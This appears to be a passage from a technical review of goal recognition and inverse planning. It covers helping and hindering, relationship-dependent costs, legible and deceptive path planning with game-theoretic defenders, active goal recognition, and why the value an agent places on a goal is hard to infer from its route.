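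At the last step, the program built 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million, yet the total running time fell by a factor of only 2.43 to 2.91. Most of that saving came from running the network less often, and pruning reduced the number of team scores by only about half, or by 39 per cent with the most noise. The version without pruning also added up team scores, so the speed-up doesn't include the time saved by adding them up.

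The evidence is also limited in other ways. The experiment had only five runs at each noise level. The observer had access to every action and state, and was given in advance the information that there were two teams of two. Thomas and colleagues leave partial observation, shared resources and larger teams to future work.

Adding up scores also requires that each team's score depend only on its own members and goal. The teams may share a workspace, but the observer must be able to judge one team's actions without assuming anything about the other team's goal. That is impossible when one team's goal is to get in the other's way.

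### Helping and hindering

An actor that wants to help someone has to do different things depending on what that person wants. It might push them, clear an obstacle or simply step aside, so no particular movement marks an action as help. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), define helping and hindering by what the actor gains instead. If actor *j* is concerned with actor *i*, then *j*'s reward is

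$$R_j = \rho \times E[R_i] - \text{cost of } j\text{'s action}$$

*E*[*R_i*] is the reward that *j* expects *i* to get, and ρ is how much *j* cares about it. ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer.

Suppose a cart blocks the robot's way to depot B, which is worth 5 to it to reach. A second robot can push the cart aside but loses 2 by doing so. Pushing brings the second robot 5ρ − 2, so it is worthwhile if ρ is above 0.4. An observer who sees the push, and has no other explanation for it, can conclude that the second robot's goal is to help. But a robot with a ρ of 1 would push the cart in exactly the same way as one with a ρ of 10, so the observer learns little about how strongly the helper cares. If the observer also doesn't know what B is worth to the first robot, they can infer only that ρ multiplied by that value exceeds 2.

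To predict a helper, the observer has to model what the helper thinks the other actor will do. Ullman and colleagues include only one level of such prediction. Their "Small" agent wants to reach a flower or a tree, and treats everyone else as moving more or less at random. Their "Large" agent may want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or it may want to help or hinder Small, and it predicts Small's moves by planning as Small would. Large doesn't consider that Small might be predicting it too. The observer works out how both agents would move under every combination of goals, compares this with how they moved, and adds up the probabilities over Small's possible goals. It can therefore conclude that Large is hindering Small without being told what Small wants.

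In a test of this, 20 adults watched short animations of the two agents in a maze. Large could push both Small and a boulder, which appeared in half of the 24 scenarios. Small's moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. Each animation stopped at four points, giving 96 clips, and after each clip people chose which of the four goals they thought Large had. In one scenario, Large wanders across both the flower and the tree, so it might want either, and then steps into Small's path. That one step was enough to switch both people's answers and the program's output to hindering.

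Ullman and colleagues built a rival model that involves no planning and uses ten visual cues, such as how far Large has just moved and whether it is getting closer to Small. They fitted this model to people's judgments. The table shows how strongly each model's outputs correlated with those judgments.

| Goal of the Large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
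| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues are enough to recognise that an agent wants a flower, and they work slightly better than planning for this. They also show that Large has some interest in Small, but often not whether that interest is friendly. The cue model also transferred badly to new scenarios. When it was trained on scenarios without a boulder and tested on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.42.

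In one case, Small is already next to the room with the flower, and Large pushes it one step towards the room before going off to the tree. People called this help, but the planning model didn't classify it as help, because Small was nearly there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. A helper in the model also never assists with a hopeless task, which people often do. Both cases suggest that people sometimes help for reasons other than the effect on the outcome.

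### Do people really plan in reverse?

A good match with people's judgments doesn't prove that people reach them by inverse planning, and the ten hand-picked cues were a weak alternative. Malik and Isik (2023) tested a stronger one, a neural network called SocialGNN, in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*. SocialGNN receives the position, speed and size of each shape in an animation, along with which shapes are touching. It has no representation of goals or plans. It learned from people's ratings of animations as friendly, neutral or adversarial, and it predicted ratings of new animations of the same kind better than an inverse-planning program did.

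On animations with unfamiliar layouts and goals, inverse planning predicted people's ratings better, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. The most likely explanation is that people use both methods, making quick visual judgments about familiar scenes and reasoning about goals in unfamiliar ones. A 2026 brain-imaging study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, found that both kinds of model helped explain activity in brain regions that respond to social scenes, which is consistent with this explanation.

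Malik and Isik's data also show that human judgment is an imperfect standard. The program that generated the animations gave each character a goal, so the raters' judgments can be checked. In about 300 of the 500 animations, the characters had no social goal, yet most raters saw about two thirds of these as friendly or adversarial. Some of these judgments are reasonable, since two characters who happen to be moving the same ball to the same place do look like collaborators. But a recogniser that matches people perfectly will share their tendency to see friendly or adversarial relationships between characters that have no social goal.

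### When the helper is mistaken

The helpers in Ullman and colleagues' model know how the world works and can predict the other agent accurately, but real helpers can be wrong about what the other person wants. In an example from Shi and colleagues' household benchmark, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. She is hindering him if she thinks he wants it on the desk, but she is trying to help if she thinks he wants it on the coffee table, even if she is mistaken.

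An observer doesn't know Sarah's beliefs, her social goal or what she thinks David wants, and several combinations of the three usually explain the same action equally well. Shi and colleagues supply two of the three in their questions, but an observer in a real home would need other evidence, such as having heard David ask for the book.

When given two of the three, PIP-ToM from *Who Knows What*, using GPT-5.4, correctly identifies whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently 89 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent for people. It answers 98 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly.

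### The same act in different relationships

How unpleasant an action is also depends on who else is involved. Two people buy one burrito and take turns biting it. We can infer little about how hungry they were if they are a couple, but if they are colleagues who barely know each other, they must have wanted the burrito badly or had no way to cut it.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, build this into inverse planning by adding discomfort to physical effort:

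$$\text{cost} = \text{effort} + \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, *I* is the intimacy of their relationship on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how fast discomfort fades as intimacy grows. With a risk of 4 and γ = 1, sharing bites causes a discomfort of only 0.4 for a close couple (*I* = 0.9) and 3.6 for near-strangers (*I* = 0.1). Near-strangers who share anyway show that they value the food more. Intimacy differs from ρ in the helping formula, since colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still not want to share bites.

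In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and judged how much a pair wanted something, how close the pair were, or how much effort the alternatives would have taken. As the formula predicts, their judgments of desire depended on the relationship. The full model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at about 0.99 in each set of experiments. A model without the discomfort term made nearly the same predictions whatever the relationship. Sharing bites also suggests a close relationship, but less strongly if the pair were starving or the nearest knife was far away.

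This tested whether the model reasons as people do, using stories set in the United States. It did not test whether pairs in real life would have wanted the burrito that much. Still, an observer who ignores the social unpleasantness of an action will underestimate how much people want something when they put up with embarrassment to get it.

### Recognising goals while pursuing one's own

The observers so far have only watched other agents. An agent that pursues its own goals in the same environment needs to know the others' goals mainly so that it can plan around them. In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (2023), Dann, Yao and colleagues built such an agent, called IGR, for a simple game in which two agents gather materials and craft things. Mining a gem takes an axe, which takes iron and a stick, and collecting gold takes a bridge, which takes iron and wood. In one scenario,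 IGR's goals are to collect both gems and gold. If the other agent is going to make an axe, there won't be enough iron and wood left for IGR to make both an axe and a bridge, so it has to choose one.

The other agent may have several goals at once. Training a model for every set of goals would soon become impractical, since ten goals have 1,024 subsets. IGR instead uses one learned model per goal and measures how badly each model predicts the other agent's actions, giving more weight to recent actions. It then keeps every goal whose model predicts nearly as well as the best one. For example, when the other agent picks up iron, IGR drops beds, cloth and rope, because only axes and bridges need iron.

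IGR then plans by simulating many possible futures. In each one, the other agent pursues whichever remaining goal currently looks most rewarding to it, then switches to the next when that goal is finished or out of reach. IGR chooses whichever of its own plans does best on average. Recognition takes less than a millisecond per decision, while the simulations take about 4.5 seconds.

Dann and colleagues compared IGR with a similar planner that ignores the other agent and with one that is given the other agent's goals. They used ten scenarios, in which the agents were allies, opponents or indifferent to each other, and four types of partner. They ran each of the 40 combinations 500 times, scoring one point for each item crafted. IGR beat the planner that ignores the other agent in all 40 combinations, by 0.79 points on average, and fell 0.20 points short of the planner that was given the goals.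 Inferring the goals therefore provided about four fifths of the benefit of being given them.

IGR could get this benefit without identifying the other agent's goals exactly, as long as it predicted the agent's next few moves. In one scenario, the other agent wanted sticks, but IGR's list of possible goals contained only cloth and planks. When the other agent ignored IGR, IGR still scored 3.94, compared with 3.49 for the planner that ignored the other agent and 5.06 for the one that knew the agent's goal. Planks and sticks both need wood, so IGR could wrongly guess planks and still correctly predict that the wood would run out.

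The experiments included only one other agent, and IGR could see all of its actions. They also show that an agent can do worse when its opponent recognises its goals. In one of the scenarios with opponents, a simple learned agent that ignored its rival finished 1.57 points ahead when the rival ignored it too. Its lead shrank to 1.25 points against IGR, and it finished slightly behind the planner that knew its goals.

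## Actors who know they are watched, and observers who act

An actor has a reason to hide its goal from a rival who could recognise it, and to show it to a helpful partner. Most recognisers account for neither, because they use the default assumption, known as *keyhole* recognition, that the actor ignores the observer.

The actor's attitude to the observer affects what the observer can infer from a given step. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, by Ang, Chan and colleagues, uses a grid with rows A (top) to E (bottom) and columns 1 to 5. An actor starts at E3, moves one square at a time, and wants to reach B1, A5 or C5.

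| First step | Actor ignores the observer | Actor wants to be understood | Actor wants to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Goal is B1 | Goal is B1 | B1, or a feint on the way to A5 or C5 |
| **Up** | Any of the three | Probably not B1, because a step left would have shown it | Any of the three |

Six of the 10 shortest routes to B1 begin with a step up, so an actor who ignores the observer and picks one of these routes at random has a 60 per cent chance of stepping up first. Combining this with the same calculation for the other two goals gives B1 a probability of 34 per cent after a step up. If the actor is trying to show the observer its goal, the same step nearly rules B1 out.

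### Plans that are easy to read

A *legible* plan is one that separates its goal from the other candidates early. Suppose the actor wants A5, and the observer divides its belief equally among the goals that a shortest route could still reach. These three routes all take six steps:

| Route to A5 | Goals still possible after each step | Average probability of A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right once, up four times, right once | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 75% |
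| Up four times, right twice | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 69% |
| Right twice, up four times | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 67% |

The actor can take the most legible route without travelling any farther. An actor heading for C5 can't do this, because every shortest route to C5 is also the start of a shortest route to A5.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend this idea from movement to any task that a standard planner can handle. Their program generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each plan, it works out what an observer would believe after one step, two steps and so on, and measures how close each of those beliefs is to certainty about the true goal. The average is the plan's legibility, *L*(π). The program then picks the plan with the highest value of

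$$L(\pi) - \gamma \lvert \pi \rvert$$

where |π| is the plan's length and γ is the penalty for each extra step.

The program has to use the observer's beliefs about the world here, which may differ from the actor's. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map doesn't show. If it takes the most efficient way round them, the commander may think it is heading for a different room. The legible plan crosses some of the obstacles and is less efficient, but it stays away from the other rooms.

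They tested the program in nine settings, with four candidate goals per problem. For five of those settings, the table compares the chosen plans with the most efficient plan, which scores 1 on both measures.

| Setting | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
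| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Network intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The price of legibility varies enormously. On the campus, a plan 10 per cent longer is about a third more legible. In block stacking, the program found that it could keep raising legibility by repeating actions in loops, and its plans grew to six times the necessary length. Raising γ to 0.1 stopped this but removed nearly all the gain in legibility too. The scores also come from a simulated observer, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work. (They do cite an earlier study by Dragan and colleagues, in which people working with a robot preferred legible movements to the cheapest ones.)

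An observer who assumes that the actor is trying to be understood can infer more from each step, but that assumption may be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a robot that takes a person's behaviour literally with one that assumes the person is choosing actions to teach it something. They prove that, when the person and the robot share the same payoff, the literal reading is more robust to being wrong about the person. The grid example may show why. A literal observer still infers B1 when a helpful actor steps left, but an observer who expects help nearly rules out B1 when an actor who ignores the observer steps up on the way there.

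### How cheap-path rules can be fooled

An actor can mislead an observer whose rule favours goals with a low extra cost, because the actor can calculate the same costs. Suppose the robot in the corridor wants depot B and knows that the observer uses extra cost with β = 1. It takes two steps left, then five steps right, which is four steps more than the direct route. After the two steps left, the observer favours A by 55 to 1. The observer ranks A first after each of the first three steps, rates the depots equal after the fourth, and ranks B first only for the last three.

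Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, call observations deceptive when some other goal looks at least as probable as the true one. By that definition, the robot deceives the observer for four steps out of seven. Two common ways to deceive are *exaggeration*, heading towards a false goal as the robot does here, and *ambiguity*, approaching several goals at once for as long as possible. Both work best on an observer who doesn't expect them. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models the adversary as a passive observer who assumes agents take optimal paths.

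Against the extra-cost rule, the deception has to end before the robot arrives, since B becomes the more probable depot as soon as the robot is fewer than three steps away from it. Masters and colleagues show that a more human-like observer can stay fooled for longer. Their observer starts each update from its previous beliefs, and replaces the fixed β with its confidence in the goal it currently favours:

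$$\text{confidence} = \exp\big(c(n' \to \hat g) - c(n \to \hat g) - c(n' \to n)\big)$$

Here *n′* is the actor's previous position, *n* is its present position and *ĝ* is the favoured goal. If the last move was on an optimal path to that goal, confidence is 1. In the corridor, a step away from the favoured depot gives a confidence of only 0.14. The observer therefore gives the record full weight when the latest move confirms its belief, and very little when the move contradicts it.

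In one example, an actor zigzags between goals 3 and 1 before finishing at goal 2. Under the standard method, the most probable goal changes each time the actor turns, and goal 2 ends with the highest probability of the three, at 49 per cent. The human-like observer gives goal 3 a probability of 96 per cent after five observations, and still gives it about 96 per cent when the actor is standing on goal 2.

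Masters and colleagues intend this as a model of a fallible observer that a deceiver could exploit, so its errors are deliberate. But part of the effect comes from counting the early moves more than once. The cost of the whole record already includes them, and multiplying by the previous beliefs counts them again at every update. An observer who wants the right answer should either start from the original priors and use the whole record, or start from its latest beliefs and use only the newest move.

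They also model limited attention and memory. If two things happen at once, their observer remembers whichever is more conspicuous and fits better with what it has already seen, as an audience follows the story a magician is telling. If the observer forgets where the actor started, it calculates every extra cost from the wrong starting point.

### Expecting to be misled

To allow for deception, the observer has to estimate how often an actor who knows it is being watched would make the observed moves under each goal. Suppose robots heading for A always walk left, while robots heading for B start with two steps left a quarter of the time. Two steps left then favour A by 4 to 1, rather than 55 to 1. If every robot heading for B started that way, those steps would be no evidence of which goal the robot had.

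The difficulty is that the frequency of feints depends on how the observer responds to them. In 2017, Ang and colleagues treated this as a game between an adversary who wants to reach a target and a defender who can protect one target at each step. The adversary loses *d* for every step it takes, and a further *q* whenever the defender is protecting its true target. What one side loses, the other gains. The adversary's expected cost for a step from position *s* is

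$$d + q\,f(s)$$

where *f*(*s*) is the probability that the defender protects the true target when the adversary is at *s*. The adversary looks for the route with the lowest total, which may not be the shortest. A very long route is no good either, because it gives the defender time to protect everything.

An adversary could easily steer a defender who always protected the target that looks most probable, so the defender in this game randomises. If the defender's probabilities depend only on the adversary's current position, a standard optimisation method can find the best ones for each position. Ang and colleagues prove that an adversary gains nothing from a more complicated strategy against such a defender, but they leave open whether the defender could do better by also using the adversary's earlier moves. As in the extra-cost calculation, the reward for reaching the target cancels out,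 so the defender can't learn how much the adversary wants the target, even from a full solution to this game.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, follow the defender's beliefs through a similar game. An attacker wants one of two goals on a grid with obstacles, and the defender starts with a 60 per cent probability on goal 1. At each step the defender adds resources to one goal, and the attacker wants as few as possible at its true goal. When both sides play their best strategies, an attacker bound for goal 2 always takes the same deceptive path. An attacker bound for goal 1 leaves that path early one time in three, and otherwise stays on it for longer. If the attacker is still on the path after the early exit, the defender's probability for goal 1 is

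$$\frac{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.5$$

The defender's belief then stays at 50 per cent for the whole ambiguous stretch, however far the attacker walks along it.

Whenever the attacker gets closer to goal 1 than it has been before, the defender's best strategy is to guard goal 1 in proportion to the new progress. Otherwise it should guard goal 2. An attacker bound for goal 1 has to cover the whole distance, so detours can't reduce the resources it meets there. On a grid where goal 1 was 15 steps away, this defender placed an average of 15 units at goal 1 when the attacker was heading there, and 6 at goal 2 when the attacker was heading there instead. A defender using the cheap-path rule placed 8.33 and 15, respectively. Weighted by the 60:40 prior, the averages are 11.4 for the best strategy and 11 for the cheap-path rule.

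That gap is small, although an attacker who knew that the defender used the cheap-path rule could adapt and might widen the gap. In Rostobaya and colleagues' tests on grids without obstacles, the cheap-path defender did just as well as the game-playing one. Deception requires a layout in which the paths to both goals run together for a while, and the corridor has no such stretch. Against this defender, a robot that wants B gains nothing by walking left, because it has to walk back while the defender guards B.

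Many encounters are also repeated. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the observer learn by showing it each complete route and its true destination afterwards. The earlier deceptive methods they tested soon failed, because the observer learned to recognise a fixed trick. If a van always drives towards the bank before turning off to the depot, for example, the observer eventually learns that this route leads to the depot. An actor that changed its routes in anticipation of what the observer would learn could keep deceiving it.

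### What suspicion costs

An observer who suspects every actor of deception discards good evidence from the honest ones. Suppose some robots always begin with two steps towards the wrong depot, and the rest choose each step honestly with β = 1. The table shows what the observer can infer from two steps left, for different assumed shares of deceivers.

| Assumed share of deceivers | Odds for A over B |
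|---|---|
| 0% | 55 to 1 |
| 1% | 32 to 1 |
| 10% | 6 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.8 to 1 |

Slight suspicion does little harm, but an observer who thinks half of all robots are deceivers learns almost nothing from an honest one, and an observer who thinks they all are will conclude that the honest robot wants B. A sensible observer treats deception as one more hypothesis, with a prior based on how much the actor stands to gain and how often such actors have deceived before.

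*Four Bridges* (2026) provides some evidence that doubting an honest agent can do harm, though the evidence comes from spoken warnings, not movement. It describes a game in which one language model knows which room is deadly and three others don't. In the 79 runs where the informed model behaved honestly, 44 per cent of the uninformed models that expressed scepticism about its warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 75 and 10 per cent. This is an association, and something else about a run could have produced both the scepticism and the bad choice. It probably wasn't that some models had already been assigned to the deadly room and so had a reason to doubt the warning, because only 15 of the 237 had been, and they were less sceptical than the others.

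### Going to look

An observer who can't tell two goals apart may be able to move somewhere with a better view. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) introduced this version of the problem with the example of a household robot that must clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen, and open the right door when a person wants to leave. Watching the person all day would leave the chores undone, so the robot has to decide when looking is worth the time.

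Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, remove the chores, so the observer only has to recognise the goal. In their introductory example, the observer can place one monitor, which signals if the actor passes. A square on the best route to both goals is a poor choice, even though the actor is almost certain to pass it. A square on the way to only one goal is much better, because the absence of a signal there is evidence for the other goal.

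To use that silence, the observer tracks the actor's position and goal together. Let *j*(*s*, *g*) be the probability that the actor is at position *s* and has goal *g*. Each update has two parts. The observer predicts where the actor has moved, then corrects the prediction using what it saw:

$$j^-(s, g) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g)\, j(s', g)$$

$$j(s, g) \propto P(o \mid s, u)\, j^-(s, g)$$

Here *s′* is the actor's previous position, *u* is the observer's own position, and *o* is what the observer saw, which may be nothing. Summing *j* over all positions gives the probability of each goal.

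Suppose the robot in the corridor takes one unseen step, with β = 1 and equal priors. The prediction is:

| | Robot is now one step left | Robot is now one step right |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal A** | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| **Goal B** | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The observer has a camera pointing at the square to the left of the start, and the picture is empty. That rules out the left-hand column, and rescaling the right-hand column gives B a probability of 88 per cent. A passive recogniser would treat the empty picture as a missing observation and keep the probability at 50 per cent.

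The observer also has to decide where to point the camera. It would like to be confident in the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal that is, so Zhang and colleagues have it maximise the confidence it *expects* to have:

$$R = \sum_g b(g)^2$$

where *b*(*g*) is its probability for goal *g*. Before looking, *R* is 0.5. Pointing the camera at the square on the left raises it to 0.79 whether or not the robot appears. Pointing it at the starting square leaves it at 0.5, because the robot has certainly left.

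Often the observer must walk several steps before it can see anything, so it has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation. For each possible move, the program draws a goal and position for the actor from its current beliefs, simulates the actor's next step and what the observer would see, and updates the beliefs. It repeats this 100 times, simulating moves more often if they have done well so far, and then makes the move with the best average result.

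The tests used grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see only a 5-by-5 area in front of it. The actor followed private costs, so its routes often looked inefficient. The table shows how often the observer ended up assigning the true goal a probability above 50 per cent.

| Observer | Small grid, actor starts near | Small grid, far | Large grid, near | Large grid, far |
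|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, passive recognition | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches and follows, passive recognition | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Joint belief, walks to actor's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Joint belief, tree search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

Following the actor helps a great deal, and so does using a joint belief. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same observations to both kinds of recogniser, the one with the joint belief did better in every configuration, mainly because it used the moments when the actor was out of sight.

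Tree search itself is less impressive. It beat the simple rule of walking to the actor's likeliest position when the actor started nearby on a large grid, but got only half as many right as that rule when the actor started far away. On large grids it searched only about four steps ahead, too few to find an actor ten squares away. But tree search doesn't need a hand-written rule for each new kind of environment.

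In a follow-up by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, the observer also infers the actor's type, such as one that avoids walls. It uses a model trained on images and text to predict the actor's moves. On small grids with the actor nearby, using all of these predictions lowered the score for early, stable recognition from 38 to 28 per cent. Ignoring the low-confidence predictions brought the score back up to 37 per cent.

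Both programs assume that the actor doesn't know about the observer. An actor who knows where the camera points can stay out of its view, so an empty picture is no longer good evidence for B.

The observer can also change the actor's surroundings instead of moving. On Ang and colleagues' grid, an actor heading for C5 can walk all four steps without revealing that it isn't going to A5. Blocking three moves (up from E3, right from C4 and up from C5) forces an actor who takes shortest routes to reveal its goal after at most two steps. Ang and colleagues also tested changes to the surroundings against adversaries who plan around the defender, this time imposing a penalty of 10 for crossing any of three chosen edges. In one example, the defender's expected score rose from 30 to 43.3, though some of that gain may come from the penalties themselves, which count towards the defender's score.

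### When the observer watches itself

An observer who acts alongside the actor can wrongly treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the actor wants, a mistake that a distant onlooker can't make. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes this mistake while presenting an assistant that infers a person's goal from actions and spoken instructions. The assistant supposes that the person has a joint plan for what both of them should do. An outsider watching the pair could reasonably treat the behaviour of both as evidence about that plan, but some earlier programs had the assistant itself reason this way.

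Suppose a person wants either a box, which they can carry alone, or a crate, which takes two people. The assistant isn't sure which, so it stands still and watches. Under the joint plan, the assistant would stand still at each turn with probability 0.9 if the person wanted the box and 0.2 if they wanted the crate. The assistant counts its own stillness as evidence of what the person wants, so after three turns it has multiplied the odds for the box by (0.9/0.2)³, or about 91. It concludes that the person doesn't need help, so it keeps standing still and counts that as further evidence.

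The assistant stood still because it was uncertain, not because the person's plan required it to. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "rain" has learned nothing about the weather, and the assistant has learned nothing about the person from a choice it made itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the assistant's acts as *interventions*, events whose cause is already known and lies outside the person's plan. Write *a*ʰ for the person's action, *a*ʳ for the assistant's, *s* for the situation and π for the joint plan. The faulty calculation weights each possible plan at every turn by

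$$P(a^h, a^r \mid s, \pi)$$

and the corrected one weights it by

$$P(a^h \mid s, \pi)$$

With the correction, three turns of standing still do not change the odds between box and crate, though what the person does during those turns can.

The assistant's acts still matter because they change the situation the person responds to. If the assistant waits and the person goes to one end of the crate and looks up, that is good evidence that the person's goal involves the crate. The same principle applies to the camera calculation in the corridor. Where the observer points the camera affects what it can see, but pointing the camera left is not itself evidence that the robot went left.

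In puzzles where a person and an assistant collect keys to reach one of four gems, the corrected program gave the true goal an average probability of 74 per cent from instructions and actions together, 55 per cent from instructions alone and 31 per cent from actions alone. Combining the two helped, but these figures do not show how much the correction contributed, because all three versions included it. The assistant also stopped updating its beliefs once it began to help, so its own inaction had little chance to mislead it in these tests.

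## Why the value of a goal is harder to infer than the goal

After the robot takes three steps to the left, an observer who started with equal priors can put the odds that depot A is its goal at about 400 to 1, but still doesn't know how far the robot would have walked to get there.

### Why the route doesn't reveal the value

Suppose the robot has settled on a goal *G*, worth *V* to it, and chooses among the plans for reaching *G* by the noisily rational rule. The net benefit of a plan π is *V* minus its cost *c*(π), so the probability of the plan is

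$$P(\pi \mid G) = \frac{\exp\{\beta (V - c(\pi))\}}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp\{\beta (V - c(\pi'))\}} = \frac{e^{\beta V}\, e^{-\beta c(\pi)}}{e^{\beta V} \sum_{\pi'} e^{-\beta c(\pi')}} = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\beta c(\pi')}}$$

Since *V* is the same for every plan, the factor *e*^(β*V*) appears in every term and cancels, leaving only the costs.

For example, the direct walk to A costs 7, and a walk with one step the wrong way and one step back costs 9. If A is worth 8, the net benefits of these walks are 1 and −1. If A is worth 800, they are 793 and 791. The difference is 2 in both cases, so with β = 1 the direct walk is 7.4 times as probable as the longer one, whatever A is worth.

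The same cancellation happens when the robot chooses one step at a time, because a step changes only the distance left to walk. But the cancellation depends on assuming that the robot can't give up and that A is worth the same whenever the robot gets there.

If the robot can give up and gain nothing, setting off for A suggests that A is worth at least the 7 steps. The later steps add little evidence, since a robot one step away from A would carry on for anything worth more than 1. The route is also evidence of A's value if A loses value with delay. Suppose each extra step takes 1 per cent off A's original worth. On a two-step detour, a robot that values A at 100 then loses an extra 2, and a robot that values it at 800 loses an extra 16, so the second robot has more reason to walk straight. But a robot with a higher β also walks straighter, so a straight walk alone doesn't show whether the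 robot places a higher value on A or has a higher β.

### Equal priors are a guess about value

The value must matter somewhere, since it affects which depot the robot chooses. It enters the calculation through the prior. If the robot compares the direct walk to A with the direct walk to B, the noisily rational rule gives

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\{\beta[(V_A - 7) - (V_B - 3)]\} = \exp\{\beta(V_A - V_B - 4)\}$$

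The prior is meant to express these odds, which apply before the robot has moved. They are even only if A is worth exactly 4 more than B, just enough to make up for the longer walk. Under this model, an observer who chooses equal priors to be neutral is therefore assuming that exact difference in value.

If the depots are worth the same and β = 1, the prior probability of depot B should be 98 per cent. Three steps to the left still favour A by 403 to 1, but combined with this prior they give odds of only 7.4 to 1 on A. Nearly all the methods in Meneguzzi and Pereira's survey start from equal priors, which amounts to assuming the goals' relative value before the actor does anything.

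Records of past trips make a better prior, but they don't measure value directly either. A robot may go to B 98 per cent of the time simply because B is closer.

Qi and Zhu (2018), in *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an early model that separates goals from values. Their simulated aerial robots watch for people entering buildings in a town, and a robot wastes time watching a building that another robot is already covering. To infer where another agent is going, a robot compares the agent's path so far with the path it would expect for each goal. A closer match gives a goal a higher likelihood, and the calculation doesn't use the goal's value.

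A separate set of numbers represents how much each goal is worth to the robot, and how much that changes if another agent is pursuing a particular goal. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore act differently. In Qi and Zhu's example, two drivers each think the other is about to change lane, but only the more aggressive one does. In this model, value affects inferences about others only through the prior, which is either uniform or based on the observing robot's own estimate of what each goal is worth. The second option assumes that other agents want what the robot wants. The robots learn their own values from rewards by trial and error, and never estimate other agents' values.

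### What one choice shows

Now suppose the robot goes to A, and the observer wants to know how much more A is worth to it than B. If the robot never makes mistakes, its choice shows only that A is worth at least 4 more, because it would go to A whether the difference was 4.01 or 4 million.

If the robot is noisily rational with β = 1, the probability of its choice depends on the difference in value as follows:

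| How much more A is worth than B | Net advantage of A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 96 | almost 1 |

The choice is strong evidence that A is worth more than B. It favours a difference of 10 over a difference of zero by 55 to 1, but a difference of 100 over a difference of 7 by only 1.05 to 1. An observer who was unsure between 7 and 100 before the trip is therefore still unsure after it. The choice sets a rough lower limit on the difference but no useful upper limit, so the observer's beliefs about values above the lower limit still depend mostly on what they believed before the trip.

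Repeating the choice helps, but slowly. The robot would have to go to A on 48 trips in a row before the odds for 100 over 7 reached 10 to 1. For 100 over 10, it would take 931 trips. (Changing the costs until the robot switches depots is much quicker.)

### Other explanations for the same choice

Even these figures depend on the observer knowing β, the robot's costs, its plans for later, and how patient it is. Over a short period, a mistake about any of these can look like a difference in value.

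Take β first. Suppose the observer watches a great many trips and finds that the robot chooses A 95.3 per cent of the time. This fixes the product of β and A's net advantage at 3, but not the two separately:

| β | How much more A is worth than B |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 104 |

The route does help somewhat here. A robot with β = 0.03 would step towards its depot only slightly more than half the time, so if the robot walks straight to A, the observer can rule out the last row. But this only works if the robot chooses depots as consistently as it takes steps. A person, for example, can choose a restaurant almost at random and then drive straight there.

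The table also relies on the known penalty for a step to set the scale. An observer who doesn't know any of the actor's penalties has no unit in which to express a value.

The actor's costs may also differ from those the observer assumes. If the corridor slopes down to the left and each step left costs the robot only 0.25, the walk to A costs 1.75 and the walk to B costs 3. The robot would then choose A even if B were worth 1 more. False beliefs can also mislead the observer, since a robot that wrongly thinks B is closed will go to A however much it values B. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that when the observer's model omits such a belief or constraint, its effect can end up in the estimated reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) estimates people's preferences, beliefs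 and biases together, and finds that several combinations often fit the same few actions.

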